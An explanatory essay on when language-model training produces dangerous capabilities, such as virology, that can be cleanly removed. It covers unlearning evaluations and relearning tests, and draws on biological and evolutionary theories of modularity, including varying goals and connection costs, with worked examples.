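# When training produces separable dangerous capabilities that can be cleanly removed

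## What a separable capability is and how removal is tested

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, picking up whatever facts and skills help it do so. Some of these are dangerous, such as how to find exploitable flaws in software or how to alter a virus. A capability is separable when a developer can remove it and leave the rest of the model working as before. Whether that is possible depends on how the network stores the capability, which in turn depends on how the developer trained it. Evolutionary biologists have long studied the related question of why natural selection built organisms with fairly distinct parts.

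Virology is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that is useful to doctors has learned how viruses enter cells, mutate and spread, and some of that knowledge would also help an attacker. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who would like to offer advanced virology to a vetted biosecurity lab and to no one else, while giving all users the same general performance. Developers usually guard against misuse by training the model to refuse or by screening queries with a second model. Both defences leave the knowledge in the model, where a determined user may still reach it. Removing it would be safer, provided that the model keeps its medical knowledge.

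### How a network gets its weights

A network's weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures error. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss on that prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how the loss on a batch of text would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with a fresh batch. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. A batch about viruses changes any weight that could have reduced the error on viruses, whatever else that weight does.

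An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of networks, copies them with random changes (mutations), scores each copy on a goal and makes the next generation from the best. Selection depends only on the score of the whole network. Mutations can add or delete a connection, whereas gradient descent on a fixed network can only push a connection's weight towards zero. Much of the biological theory of modularity rests on simulations that use evolutionary algorithms, so its conclusions may not carry over to language models, which are trained by gradient descent.

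Weight decay is a training penalty on the sum of squared weights. Because the weights are squared, one weight of size 1 adds as much to the penalty as a hundred weights of size 0.1. In practice, weight decay shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step unless learning from the data offsets it. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained language models of 254 million weights with a decay setting of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0006, which shrinks each weight by about 0.006% per step.

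### Two definitions of a module

A module is a part of a network whose components interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. Under the structural definition, which is based only on the network's connections, a good division has fewer connections between groups than chance would produce. Newman pointed out in *Modularity and community structure in networks* that minimizing the number of connections between groups is not enough, because putting every node into one group reduces the count to zero without revealing any structure.

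The modularity score, Q, captures this. It is the share of a network's connections that fall inside its groups, minus the share that random wiring would put there if every node kept its number of connections:

Q = sum over groups of [ l/m − (d/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of connections in the network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the sum of the connection counts of the group's nodes.

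Two triangles joined by a single connection have six nodes and seven connections in total, so m = 7. Each triangle has l = 3, and its nodes have 2, 2 and 3 connections, so d = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.179, so Q is about 0.36. Two equal groups can score at most 0.5. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) gives 0.3 to 0.4 as the range in which groups are usually well defined, but warns that the best attainable Q tends to rise with the size of the network.

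There is another catch. Usually nobody knows the groups in advance, so a program searches for the division with the highest Q, and such a search can find a high score even in random wiring, as *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* explains. Sparse random networks are especially prone to this. The remedy is a normalised score, which Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, calculate as

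Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Qrand is the average Q of shuffled versions of the network, and Qmax is the highest possible Q, 1 − 1/M for M modules. If shuffled versions of the two triangles averaged 0.2 (an invented figure), Qm would be 0.157/0.3, or about 0.52. A score of zero means the network is no more modular than the average shuffled version.

Under the functional definition, two capabilities are separable if each can be damaged without harming the other, however the system is wired. This pattern is called double dissociation: damaging part A harms only function A, and damaging part B harms only function B. The idea comes from neuropsychology. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca's patients could understand speech but not produce it, while Carl Wernicke's spoke fluently but incoherently and could not understand speech, and the two groups had injuries in different places. Finding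 only half of the pattern is weaker evidence, because the function that failed might just be more fragile. This is the definition that matters to a developer, because removing a capability means damaging the model deliberately.

A network can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 neurons, each of which saw one handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The halves therefore needed to exchange only one bit, and each could in principle specialise in its own digit. They varied the number of connections between the halves and measured specialisation in three ways. At a Q of 0.35, about the score of the two triangles, they found little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures,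 it began to rise only above a Q of 0.49, where fewer than one in a hundred of the possible connections between the halves remained. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with halves of 25 neurons and again found only weak specialisation at scores above 0.4. These are toy networks, but they show that modular wiring does not guarantee specialised function. The same is true in living cells. When Parter and his co-workers divided the chemical network of *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, into structural modules, most of the modules mixed several metabolic functions.

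The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut trained in 1995 to derive a word's meaning from its spelling. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they made more use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back. Cutting those connections hurt concrete words more, and cutting the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more. This looks like a double dissociation, but the network had no separate module for either kind of word. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributes them to chance. Among many damaged networks, a few will happen to be much worse at one function than at the other. The word "only" in the definition should therefore be applied strictly, and a single selective lesion is weak evidence that a capability is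 separable.

### Localized is not the same as separate

Localization and entanglement are different properties, though people conflate them. Localization is where in the model's parameters (its weights) a capability is stored. Entanglement is how much the material to forget shares representations or parameters with the material to keep.

Suppose one layer of a model has 1,000 units. Questions about making a flu virus spread faster depend only on units 1 to 10, which are 1% of the layer. Questions about which strains to put in next year's vaccine depend on units 1 to 40. The attack capability is localized, but it is also entangled with the vaccine knowledge, because zeroing units 1 to 10 removes the first and breaks the second. Another capability could be scattered across one unit in each of a hundred layers and still be easy to remove, if those units serve no other purpose. Shared neurons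 do not quite prove entanglement, since two capabilities may use the same neurons in different combinations, and some modules may be subspaces (sets of directions in the network's activity) instead of sets of neurons.

Wybitul and his co-authors measured how entangled two subjects are in a model from its activations. They fed the model texts on each subject, averaged the final layer's activations over each text to get one point per text, and compared the two sets of points. Heavy overlap suggests shared structure. The measure is indirect because it covers only one layer and does not show which weights the subjects share.

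### The tests

A removal experiment needs three kinds of text. Forget data cover the capability to be removed, retain data cover what must stay, and adjacent data cover closely related subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used English Wikipedia, with biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text, as the stand-in for a dangerous capability. The adjacent subjects were medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Wybitul and colleagues later used the same division.

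After removal, loss on the forget data should be higher. A rise of 0.4, the level at which Wybitul's group compared its models, means that the model assigns the correct next token, on a geometric average, about two-thirds of the probability it did before. A high loss can mislead, because a model might assign almost no probability to a few biological terms and still predict the rest of an article as well as before. Shilov and colleagues therefore recalibrated the outputs before measuring loss, and checked that it had risen across biology tokens in general. Loss is also only a proxy for dangerous capabilities, but their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests that probe those capabilities directly.

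Retain cost is the rise in loss on retain data that the removal causes. It is a useful comparison between methods only when they produce equal forgetting, because a method that does nothing has a retain cost of zero. Researchers therefore run each method at several strengths, plot forget loss against retain loss, and compare the methods at the same forget loss.

Knowledge of adjacent subjects is harder to preserve because it is closest to the forgotten material. In the Wybitul experiments, the unlearning methods trained only on forget and retain data, so nothing protected this knowledge. For a developer who wants a medical model without attack knowledge, performance on adjacent subjects matters more than performance on unrelated ones such as geography.

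The usual way to judge how far the forget loss should rise is to compare the model with one trained from scratch on data that leaves out the dangerous text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines successful unlearning as behaviour similar to that of a model retrained without the forget data. Wybitul's group also used a filtered model to decide when to stop, treating any rise in forget loss beyond a small margin above that model's as general damage. Some harm to neighbouring subjects is unavoidable, since it occurs even when nothing is removed from a trained model. The Shilov model that never saw the biology articles did worse on adjacent subjects than a model trained on all the data.

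Filtering is also an imperfect standard. Articles with other labels contain some biology, so the Shilov team trained one model without the biology articles and another without biology or adjacent subjects. The stricter filter kept out more biology, but also a good deal of chemistry and medicine. Real filters miss some of their target and flag material that isn't part of it. One classifier for hazardous biology that the team cites caught 98% of its target, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous biology, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

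None of these measurements shows why a model fails on forget data. The knowledge may be gone, which is removal, or something may block its expression, which is suppression. The relearning test distinguishes the two. The tester retrains the model on forget data and records how quickly the capability returns. If the weights still hold the knowledge, a little training restores the capability. Otherwise, the model has to learn the subject again and should need about as much training as a model that never saw it.

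The Shilov group retrained its models on an even mix of biology and other text until their biology loss fell back to that of an unfiltered model. The model trained without biology articles needed 325 steps, and the strictly filtered one 350. The group also tested representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a post-hoc method, meaning one that changes an already trained model. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on forget text towards random directions. The RMU model needed only 50 steps, so most of the biology knowledge had apparently remained in it. Roland and colleagues saw a similar recovery with another post-hoc method and drew the same conclusion. Recovery is even stronger evidence of remaining knowledge when the retraining text is harmless and does not contain the forgotten content, because such text cannot have taught it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes unlearned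 models that recover in this way. A survey of the field, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), concludes that no existing method reliably matches retraining without the forget set.

Comparing how much models regain in retraining can be misleading if removal left them with different scores. If removal lowers one model's score on dangerous questions to 30% and another's to 50%, and retraining brings both to 60%, the first has regained three times as much, but both are equally dangerous. For this reason, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models that start from nearly the same level of forgetting. Slow relearning can also have causes other than absence of the capability. In *DETER* (2026), models whose developers actively suppressed a subject during pretraining, as well as filtering it out, resisted relearning substantially more than models with filtering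 alone, so missing knowledge can't be the only explanation. Fast recovery is therefore good evidence that a capability was only suppressed, but slow recovery is weaker evidence that it was removed.

### Five views and five questions

Researchers and theorists have offered five views on when training produces a capability that would pass these tests.

- Networks form modules when their goals keep changing but keep the same sub-problems (modularly varying goals).
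- A connection cost, meaning a penalty on the number or length of connections, produces modules even when the goal stays fixed.
- Selection for evolvability, the capacity to produce useful changes quickly when goals change, favours modular networks.
- Gradient descent mixes capabilities together, because it uses any weight that helps.
- Separation has to be imposed during training, for instance by gradient routing, which controls the parameters that learn from each kind of text.

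The disagreement is over five questions. Does ordinary training vary its goals or reward adaptability in anything like the way the biological theories require? Does it penalize connections? How separate are the capabilities of existing models? Can a more separable capability be removed more cleanly, and does it stay removed? Are dangerous capabilities distinct enough from useful ones for any training method to separate them?

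## The view that changing goals produce modules

Organisms have fairly distinct parts. The heart pumps blood and the liver filters it, and changes to a few genes can give a fly legs where its antennae should be, which would hardly be possible if the instructions for legs were mixed in with those for everything else. Circuits and networks evolved on a computer are seldom so modular. They tend to connect nearly everything to everything, and an engineer reading the wiring diagram usually can't tell what any one part is for. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) give two reasons for this in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. Non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones, and they usually score slightly higher. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modularity, because so many mutations link one module to another that at least one almost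 always raises the score.

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, proposed that changing goals explain the difference. Most simulations score every generation on the same task, whereas an organism's surroundings keep changing. In the institute's *Switching Goals*, Kashtan gives the examples of eating, escaping predators and reproducing, which an organism must do in every environment, but in different combinations. Under such modularly varying goals, a system with a separate part for each sub-problem can adapt by changing only one part or the links between parts, whereas the same adjustment in a tangled design disturbs everything else.

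### Circuits and networks under alternating goals

Kashtan and Alon first evolved circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1, and any logical function can be built from enough of them. The circuits received four inputs, x, y, w and z, and had to compute

(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In some runs this goal stayed constant. In others it switched every 20 generations between this function and the same function with OR in place of AND. The switch is drastic: the right answer changes for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that was perfect in one generation gets half its answers wrong in the next. But both goals need the same two XORs.

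The constant goal typically led to compact circuits of about 10 gates with no separable parts. The alternating goals typically led to slightly larger circuits, of 11 gates in one published example, with three modules. Two of the modules each computed an XOR, and the third combined their outputs with AND or OR, depending on the current goal.

In their review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) report that randomly varying goals produced no modularity, and that systems which started out modular quickly became less so under a constant goal.

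The second experiment used small neural networks that read a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Certain patterns on each half counted as an object. The goal alternated between detecting whether both sides had an object and detecting whether at least one did. Kashtan and Alon again found non-modular networks under a constant goal. Under alternating goals, they found one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined the two answers. All of these networks evolved by mutation and selection, without gradient descent.

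### Faster evolution and unfamiliar goals

In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon measured how many generations a random population needed to reach a given goal. Populations reached it faster when goals changed over time, and the speed-up was larger for harder goals. For logic circuits, it grew roughly as the number of generations needed under a constant goal, raised to the power 0.7. If one goal takes ten times as long as another when held constant, its speed-up is about five times as large, so it takes only about twice as long under varying goals. The proposed explanation is that a population with a constant goal gets stuck on a local peak, where every small change lowers its score. When the goal changes, the peaks move and the population can climb again.

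In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) asked whether such populations could also adapt to new goals. They evolved logic circuits and RNA molecules, with the RNA's goal being to fold into a given shape. They varied the circuits' goals by replacing one XOR with EQ, which gives 1 when its two inputs are equal. After a few thousand generations of changing goals, the circuits and molecules could often adapt to a familiar goal within a single generation, with one or two mutations. Those evolved under a constant goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations.

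The populations with varied goals also adapted quickly to new combinations of familiar sub-goals, and even to goals in which one sub-goal was new. They had no such advantage on randomly chosen goals, and sometimes adapted to them more slowly than populations from a constant environment. They had apparently learned the general form of their past goals, in which one function handles x and y, another handles w and z, and a third combines the results. This is the best evidence from the simulations that the modules correspond to the sub-problems and not just to the particular goals used.

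The evidence from nature is less direct. Parter, Kashtan and Alon found in 2007 that bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks. This correlation fits the theory but can have other causes. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) also points out that it is unclear how many natural environments change in a modular way, or fast enough to matter.

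### A version that can be solved exactly

The simulations show that the effect can occur, but it is hard to see in them why it does. In 2009 Kashtan and his co-workers replaced the circuits with a system simple enough to solve on paper. The system is a square matrix A, whose entries are the weights from each input to each output. Given a list of inputs v, it produces the outputs Av. A goal consists of one or more inputs, collected in a matrix V, and the outputs wanted for them, collected in U. The fitness of A is

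F(A) = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. F₀ is the highest possible benefit. The last term is the squared error, and the middle term is a cost for large weights, which the small number ε keeps minor compared with getting the answer right. A is modular if its non-zero entries form separate blocks along the diagonal, so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs.

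Suppose a matrix maps two inputs to two outputs, and the goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). The first output is a₁₁ + a₁₂, which must equal 1. The weights (1, 0), (½, ½) and (3, −2) all achieve this with zero error, so the best choice is the one with the lowest cost. The squares of 1 and 0 add up to 1, while those of ½ and ½ add up to ½, the lowest possible total. The same holds for the second output. For small ε, the best matrix therefore has ½ in every entry and a total cost of ε, while the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, has a cost of 2ε. The best matrix isn't modular, because each output depends equally on both inputs.

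Now let the goal alternate with a second one, turning (1, −1) into (1, −1). On its own, this goal also has a mixed solution, with ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere. But to satisfy both goals the first output needs

a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1 and a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1

and the only solution is a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0. The second output likewise needs the weights 0 and 1. The only matrix that satisfies both goals is the identity, in which each output depends only on its own input.

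When the switching is very fast, what matters is the average of the two goals. The average squared error for the first output is

½(a₁₁ + a₁₂ − 1)² + ½(a₁₁ − a₁₂ − 1)² = (a₁₁ − 1)² + a₁₂²

which is smallest at exactly (1, 0). The cost term still favours smaller weights, but it shifts this solution only by an amount of order ε.

#### Why alternation is faster

In the model, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness. With the first goal held constant, the sum a₁₁ + a₁₂ approaches its final value exponentially at a rate of 2(2 + ε), but the difference a₁₁ − a₁₂ shrinks at a rate of only 2ε. If ε is 0.001, the sum settles on a timescale of about a quarter of a time unit, and the difference on a timescale of 500 units. The fitness is shaped like a long ridge. The weights reach the top quickly, then move slowly along it towards (½, ½) because it is nearly flat.

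The second goal also has a ridge, at right angles to the first, so a direction that is flat under one goal is steep under the other. With fast alternation, both the sum and the difference settle on a timescale of about half a time unit. In general, convergence takes time of order 1/ε under a constant goal and of order 1 under alternating goals. The goals must switch at intervals shorter than 1/ε, because otherwise the weights have time to creep towards the mixed solution of the current goal.

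This speed-up differs slightly from the one in the circuit simulations, which measured the time until a population first solved the goal. In the matrix model, the weights solve a constant goal almost at once, when they reach the ridge, but take much longer to reach the solution with the lowest penalty among the many available. The model also has no local peaks in which to get stuck, as Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge. It explains well why alternation leads to a modular solution, but only part of why alternation helped the circuits solve hard goals.

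#### When modules fail to form or fade away

Larger matrices behave in the same way. In an example with three inputs and outputs, the constant goal had a modular solution with a penalty of 5ε and a mixed one with a penalty of 3.7ε, so evolution settled on the mixed one. When the goal alternated between two that shared the same modular solution, evolution settled on the modular solution despite its higher penalty. When the two goals had slightly different modular solutions, the weights first became modular and then moved between those solutions at each switch. The original circuits are closer to this last case, because AND and OR needed slightly different wiring.

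Random goals don't produce modules because, in a larger system, two randomly chosen goals generally have no solution in common. The weights stay near the point where the two sets of solutions come closest, and solve neither goal well. Occasionally two unrelated goals share a non-modular solution, and alternation then leads quickly to it. So alternation favours whatever solution the goals share, and that solution is modular only when the goals were designed to share a modular one. Lorenz and colleagues therefore class these results as "templated modularity".

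The modules also last only if the goals keep changing. If the second goal disappears, the first row of the matrix moves from (1, 0) back along the ridge towards (½, ½). With ε at 0.001, the gap between the two weights halves in about 350 time units. For a developer, this would mean that modules formed early in training could fade if later training focused on a narrower goal.

#### The link to gradient descent

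Kashtan and his co-workers described these dynamics as hill-climbing by a population, and they found similar results with evolutionary algorithms. But moving each weight in proportion to the slope of F is gradient ascent on fitness, which is equivalent to gradient descent on the squared error with weight decay of strength ε. The equations therefore describe a neural network with a single linear layer and a population of bacteria equally well. At least in this small case, the argument applies to trained networks without relying on mutation or selection.

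The fast-switching result suggests that the goals may not have to change over time. If rapid alternation is equivalent to averaging the two goals, training on a shuffled mixture of examples from both should also give the identity matrix. The goals would only have to supply enough information between them to rule out the mixed solutions.

The main limit on the comparison is that a single-layer model has no hidden units, the units between input and output. Entanglement in a language model largely concerns hidden units that serve several subjects at once, so a model without them can't show whether varied goals would separate those subjects.

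### From organisms to trained networks

Some AI safety researchers have drawn a much broader conclusion from this work. They argue that any system under pressure to do well in an environment will tend to develop a structure that mirrors the parts of the environment that matter to it. This would apply to organisms, human brains and networks trained by gradient descent. A system should develop separate parts to meet demands that vary independently, but its structure should be tangled if the demands never vary. Trained networks should therefore contain modules, and people who know the environment should be able to recognise what many of the modules do.

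As evidence, proponents cite the modularity of living things, the circuit simulations and reports of recognisable components in trained image networks. The matrix model gives a precise example of the mirroring. Kashtan and colleagues showed that the blocks in the evolved matrix match the blocks in the correlations between the goals' inputs and outputs, so in that sense the data already contain the structure of the solution.

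If the argument is right, it is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a dangerous capability, because developers could look for an existing module instead of having to build one. Training would separate capabilities without special help, along divisions that already exist in the world. Knowledge of how to alter viruses, for example, would form its own module to the extent that the need for it varies independently of the need for other knowledge.

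The argument has been hard to turn into a testable claim, partly because doing so requires a definition of modular change that works for neural networks. Under one proposal from 2022, a change from one loss function to another is modular if there is a good network for each loss such that the two networks have identical weights everywhere except inside one module. Adapting to such a change should be fast. If the module holds a tenth of the weights, training has only a tenth as many to search through. But large networks have many more weights than they need. If any task can be done with 10% of them, a network could do either of two unrelated tasks with the same 10% and leave the other 90% unchanged, so every change would count as modular. The proposers accepted that this was a real problem.

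The experiments are also easier than the case of language because their sub-problems arrived through separate inputs: x and y for one XOR and w and z for the other, or the left and right halves of the retina. In the matrix model, too, a module is by definition a group of outputs with its own group of inputs. A language model, by contrast, receives virology and medicine through the same vocabulary, and often in the same sentence. The experiments show that varied goals can keep separate streams of information apart, which is a weaker result than showing that they can separate two subjects that arrive mixed together.

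### The failed replication of the retina experiment

In 2022 a team of AI safety researchers tried to repeat the retina experiment as a first step towards testing the theory on modern networks. They evolved small neural networks under a constant goal and under goals that alternated between "both sides" and "either side". The networks were non-modular in both conditions. Changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method made no difference.

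The replication was not exact. The team used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon for choosing which networks became parents, although they also tried several others. They left out the logic circuits because the neural networks were easier to implement. They thought an effect meant to explain modularity throughout biology shouldn't depend on such details. This is a fair criticism of the broad theory, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong. The team described its own conclusion as tentative and was working on a closer replication.

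They also suggested why modules might fail to appear. A modular network adapts fairly well to any change that keeps the same sub-problems. But if the same switch between goals recurs many times, evolution may find a tangled network that handles that switch with even fewer changes than a modular network would need. Repeating the switch would then select for networks tuned to it, much as a student who sees the same two exam papers every year can memorise both without learning the subject. The researchers had not tested this idea, and they acknowledged that their evolutionary algorithm might instead have been unable to find the modular solutions.

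Two earlier results count against the tuning explanation as a general rule. Clune and colleagues found modular networks in their own retina runs when the goals alternated, although the effect was weaker when the goals changed slowly. In the 2008 experiments by Parter and colleagues, circuits evolved on a few repeated goals still adapted quickly to new ones, which networks tuned to particular switches should not be able to do. Repeating a few goals therefore doesn't always prevent modules from forming. It may prevent them under some evolutionary algorithms and not others, in which case changing goals do produce modules, but less reliably than the 2005 results suggested.

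To test this, the 2022 team proposed drawing each new goal from a large set with the same sub-problems and never using one twice, instead of alternating between two goals. A network could not tune itself to a switch that it would never meet again. If modules appeared with constantly new goals but not with simple alternation, that would support the tuning explanation. If they still failed to appear, the algorithm might be unable to find them, or the constant novelty might prevent it from settling on any solution. Starting some runs from a network that is already modular would help distinguish these two possibilities. If that network stayed modular and kept solving the new goals, that would suggest the algorithm had been unable to find modules in the other runs.

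## The view that costly connections produce modules

Under the second view, modules can form even when the goal never changes. An organism has to build and maintain its connections, spend energy sending signals along them, and wait for the signals to arrive. More or longer connections take more energy and time, so selection should favour organisms that manage with fewer and shorter ones, and modules would form as a by-product. The neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal suggested something like this in 1899. In 1992 two researchers found that a preference for short connections made learning networks more modular, but a later attempt with other learning algorithms did not reproduce the result. Clune and colleagues tested the idea on evolving networks in 2013.

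### The retina experiment with a cost on wiring

They reused the eight-pixel retina but kept the goal constant. The network always had to answer whether both halves contained an object. Performance was the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. Selection depended on performance alone in 50 runs, and on both performance and connection cost in another 50.

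The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, so one connection of length 2 added as much to the cost as four of length 1. The strength of a connection did not affect the cost. The inputs and the output had fixed positions, and a program placed the units in between to minimize the total.

Clune's team kept this cost separate from the performance score instead of subtracting it. The algorithm usually compared two networks on performance alone. In a quarter of comparisons it also used cost, and ranked one network above the other only if it was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Performance therefore counted for more than cost.

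| Median result, or share of runs | Performance alone | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Left and right pixels fall in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| One unit solves the left half and another the right | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |

When the goal changed the other way, from "either side" to "both sides", networks evolved on performance alone needed a median of 222.5 generations to adapt, while those evolved with a connection cost needed 12. The cost still applied after the switch, so some of the advantage may come from the cost itself rather than from the structure the networks already had.

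Penalizing connections improved performance, even though it added a constraint. Clune's group needed 110 runs to obtain 50 perfect networks with the penalty, and 320 without it. They suggest that a network with fewer connections has fewer weights to get right, and that a mutation in a modular network disturbs only one part of it. They also searched for the best network at each combination of connection penalty and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, which explains why selecting for performance alone does not favor modules. However, the perfect networks with the lowest penalty were modular.

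In runs by Clune and colleagues, alternating goals produced modules without any connection cost, so Clune's statement in their press material that "Without a cost, modules never form" is too strong. A connection cost alone produced about as much modularity as alternating goals did at their best, and the two together produced more.

#### How much of the effect is real structure

When the team shuffled the positions of the inputs, the median Q was still 0.35, and a penalty based only on the number of connections gave similar results. This suggests that the modules did not form only because the left pixels lay on the left and the right pixels on the right, a layout in which a penalty on length might separate the halves. Without a penalty, no modules formed even when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, because selection kept the connections.

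Results from a task without separate parts fit the theory less well. The network had to report whether any four of eight pixels were black, which requires information from all eight. The connection cost also raised Q on this task, though not as high as on the retina task, so some of the increase has nothing to do with sub-problems. Sparse networks (those with few of their possible connections) get a higher raw Q by chance. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, random networks of ten nodes averaged 0.28 with 20 connections and 0.14 with 50, and the difference disappeared once the scores were normalised.

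The rise from 0.18 to 0.42 therefore probably overstates the effect. The separation of left and right pixels is better evidence, because random sparseness would be unlikely to follow the division of the task so often. Even so, 44% of the runs with a connection cost did not separate the two sides. The effect was clearer on logic problems made of several XORs, where the connection cost produced a module for each sub-problem in nearly every run, while selection for performance alone almost never did.

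In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, Tosh tested whether larger networks would become modular without a connection cost by evolving networks with 96 inputs and 48 hidden units. Earlier work had shown that modular networks of this size, with their wiring fixed in advance, performed better than non-modular ones. But when the wiring could evolve, the networks became no more modular than chance and performed worse than the fixed modular ones, apparently because no series of small improvements led to the modular design. Copying a whole working module and then letting the copies evolve did produce better networks, with up to 16 modules, but this method needs an existing module to copy.

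### The same cost produces hierarchy

A hierarchical network combines small modules into larger ones. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues evolved networks on a hierarchical problem with eight inputs. One solution was to combine neighbouring pairs of inputs with AND, combine those four results in pairs with XOR, and combine the last two with AND. Selection rewarded only the final answer, so networks could reach it in other ways.

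Networks evolved on performance alone tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer. Networks evolved with a connection cost were more modular and hierarchical, and their units solved many more of the intermediate steps. Both groups ended with similar scores, but the second group reached them faster and adapted faster to new problems that shared some of those steps.

Mengistu's team then kept the connection cost but also selected against modularity. The resulting networks had a Q as low as that of networks evolved on performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the intermediate steps and adapted faster. Q alone therefore does not establish whether a network has useful internal parts.

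### Whether organisms pay for connections

Some AI safety researchers doubt that connection costs explain modularity throughout biology. If these costs were a serious constraint, organisms should spend a large share of their resources on connections, and most do not seem to. A bacterium, for example, needs few copies of each signalling molecule, so making them uses little of its resources. The researchers also doubt that the mechanism is robust enough to explain why almost every known organism has modules, because a very small cost would have no effect and a very large one would remove connections that the organism needs.

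The brain is the best case for the theory, and the theory's critics accept that case. Several studies have found that nervous systems keep their total wiring short, either by avoiding long connections or by positioning neurons efficiently. Blood vessels are similarly economical. For other systems, Clune and colleagues suggest less obvious connection costs, which they leave as hypotheses for future work. An extra step in a signalling pathway may delay a vital response, and only a limited number of regulatory molecules can bind near a gene.

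Their results held when connection cost counted in every comparison instead of a quarter of them. But their algorithm treats performance and cost as separate measures and keeps a range of compromises between the two. A procedure that adds the cost to a single score has to fix the balance in advance, so its results may be more sensitive to that choice.

### Mutations that add and mutations that multiply

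Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, propose a mechanism for modularity that depends on how mutations alter connection strength and needs neither changing goals nor a penalty on connections. Most simulations use a sum rule, under which a mutation adds a random number to a weight. Friedlander's team argues that a product rule, under which a mutation multiplies the weight by a random number, is closer to biology. A mutation that changes the bonds between two molecules shifts their binding energy, and because binding strength depends exponentially on that energy, the shift multiplies the strength.

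Their simplest example has two weights, x and y, and the fitness

F = −(x + y − 1)²

The maximum fitness is zero, and every point on the line x + y = 1 achieves it. Selection brings a population to the line under either rule, but what happens next depends on the mutations.

Fitness depends only on the sum u = x + y, so selection holds u near 1 and has no effect on the difference v = x − y. Under the sum rule, mutations push v up or down by the same typical amount whatever its value. The population therefore spreads along the line u = 1, with a variance in v that grows in proportion to time, and does not concentrate at points where a weight is zero.

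Under the product rule, the size of a change depends on the size of the weight. A 10% change moves a weight of 0.5 by 0.05, but a weight of 0.01 by only 0.001. A small weight tends to stay small, because getting from 0.001 back to 0.5 would take a net gain of about 65 increases of 10%. Selection does little to stop it from shrinking further, since x + y barely changes as x goes from 0.001 to 0.0005. Growth is harder, because a much larger x would change the sum too much unless y fell to match. The population therefore gathers near (0, 1) or (1, 0), where one of the two connections has almost vanished. Without selection, both weights would shrink towards zero.

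Multiplying by random numbers centred on 1 also tends to shrink weights. Factors of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, but applying both leaves a weight at 0.75 of its original size. This bias helps produce sparse solutions but is not essential, since Friedlander's group also obtained them with a symmetric rule.

The same line appeared in the solvable model of 2009, where a small penalty on squared weights favoured (½, ½). A penalty on the number of connections would favour (1, 0), which needs one connection instead of two. Whether a penalty encourages separation therefore depends on what it applies to.

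### Why a modular goal can leave the parts mixed

The second model of Friedlander and colleagues has a middle layer. A matrix B carries the inputs to the middle layer, and a matrix A carries the results to the outputs, so the whole network computes AB. Fitness is highest when AB equals a goal matrix G. Suppose G is the identity matrix, so that each output should simply copy its own input. No goal could be more modular, yet these two matrices achieve it:

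A = [ 2 1 ; 1 1 ]  B = [ 1 −1 ; −1 2 ]

The semicolons separate rows. An input of (1, 0) becomes (1, −1) in the middle layer and (1, 0) at the output. Each middle unit responds to both inputs and feeds both outputs, and the unwanted effects cancel. The network appears to compute two independent functions if you look only at its inputs and outputs, but removing either middle unit would break both.

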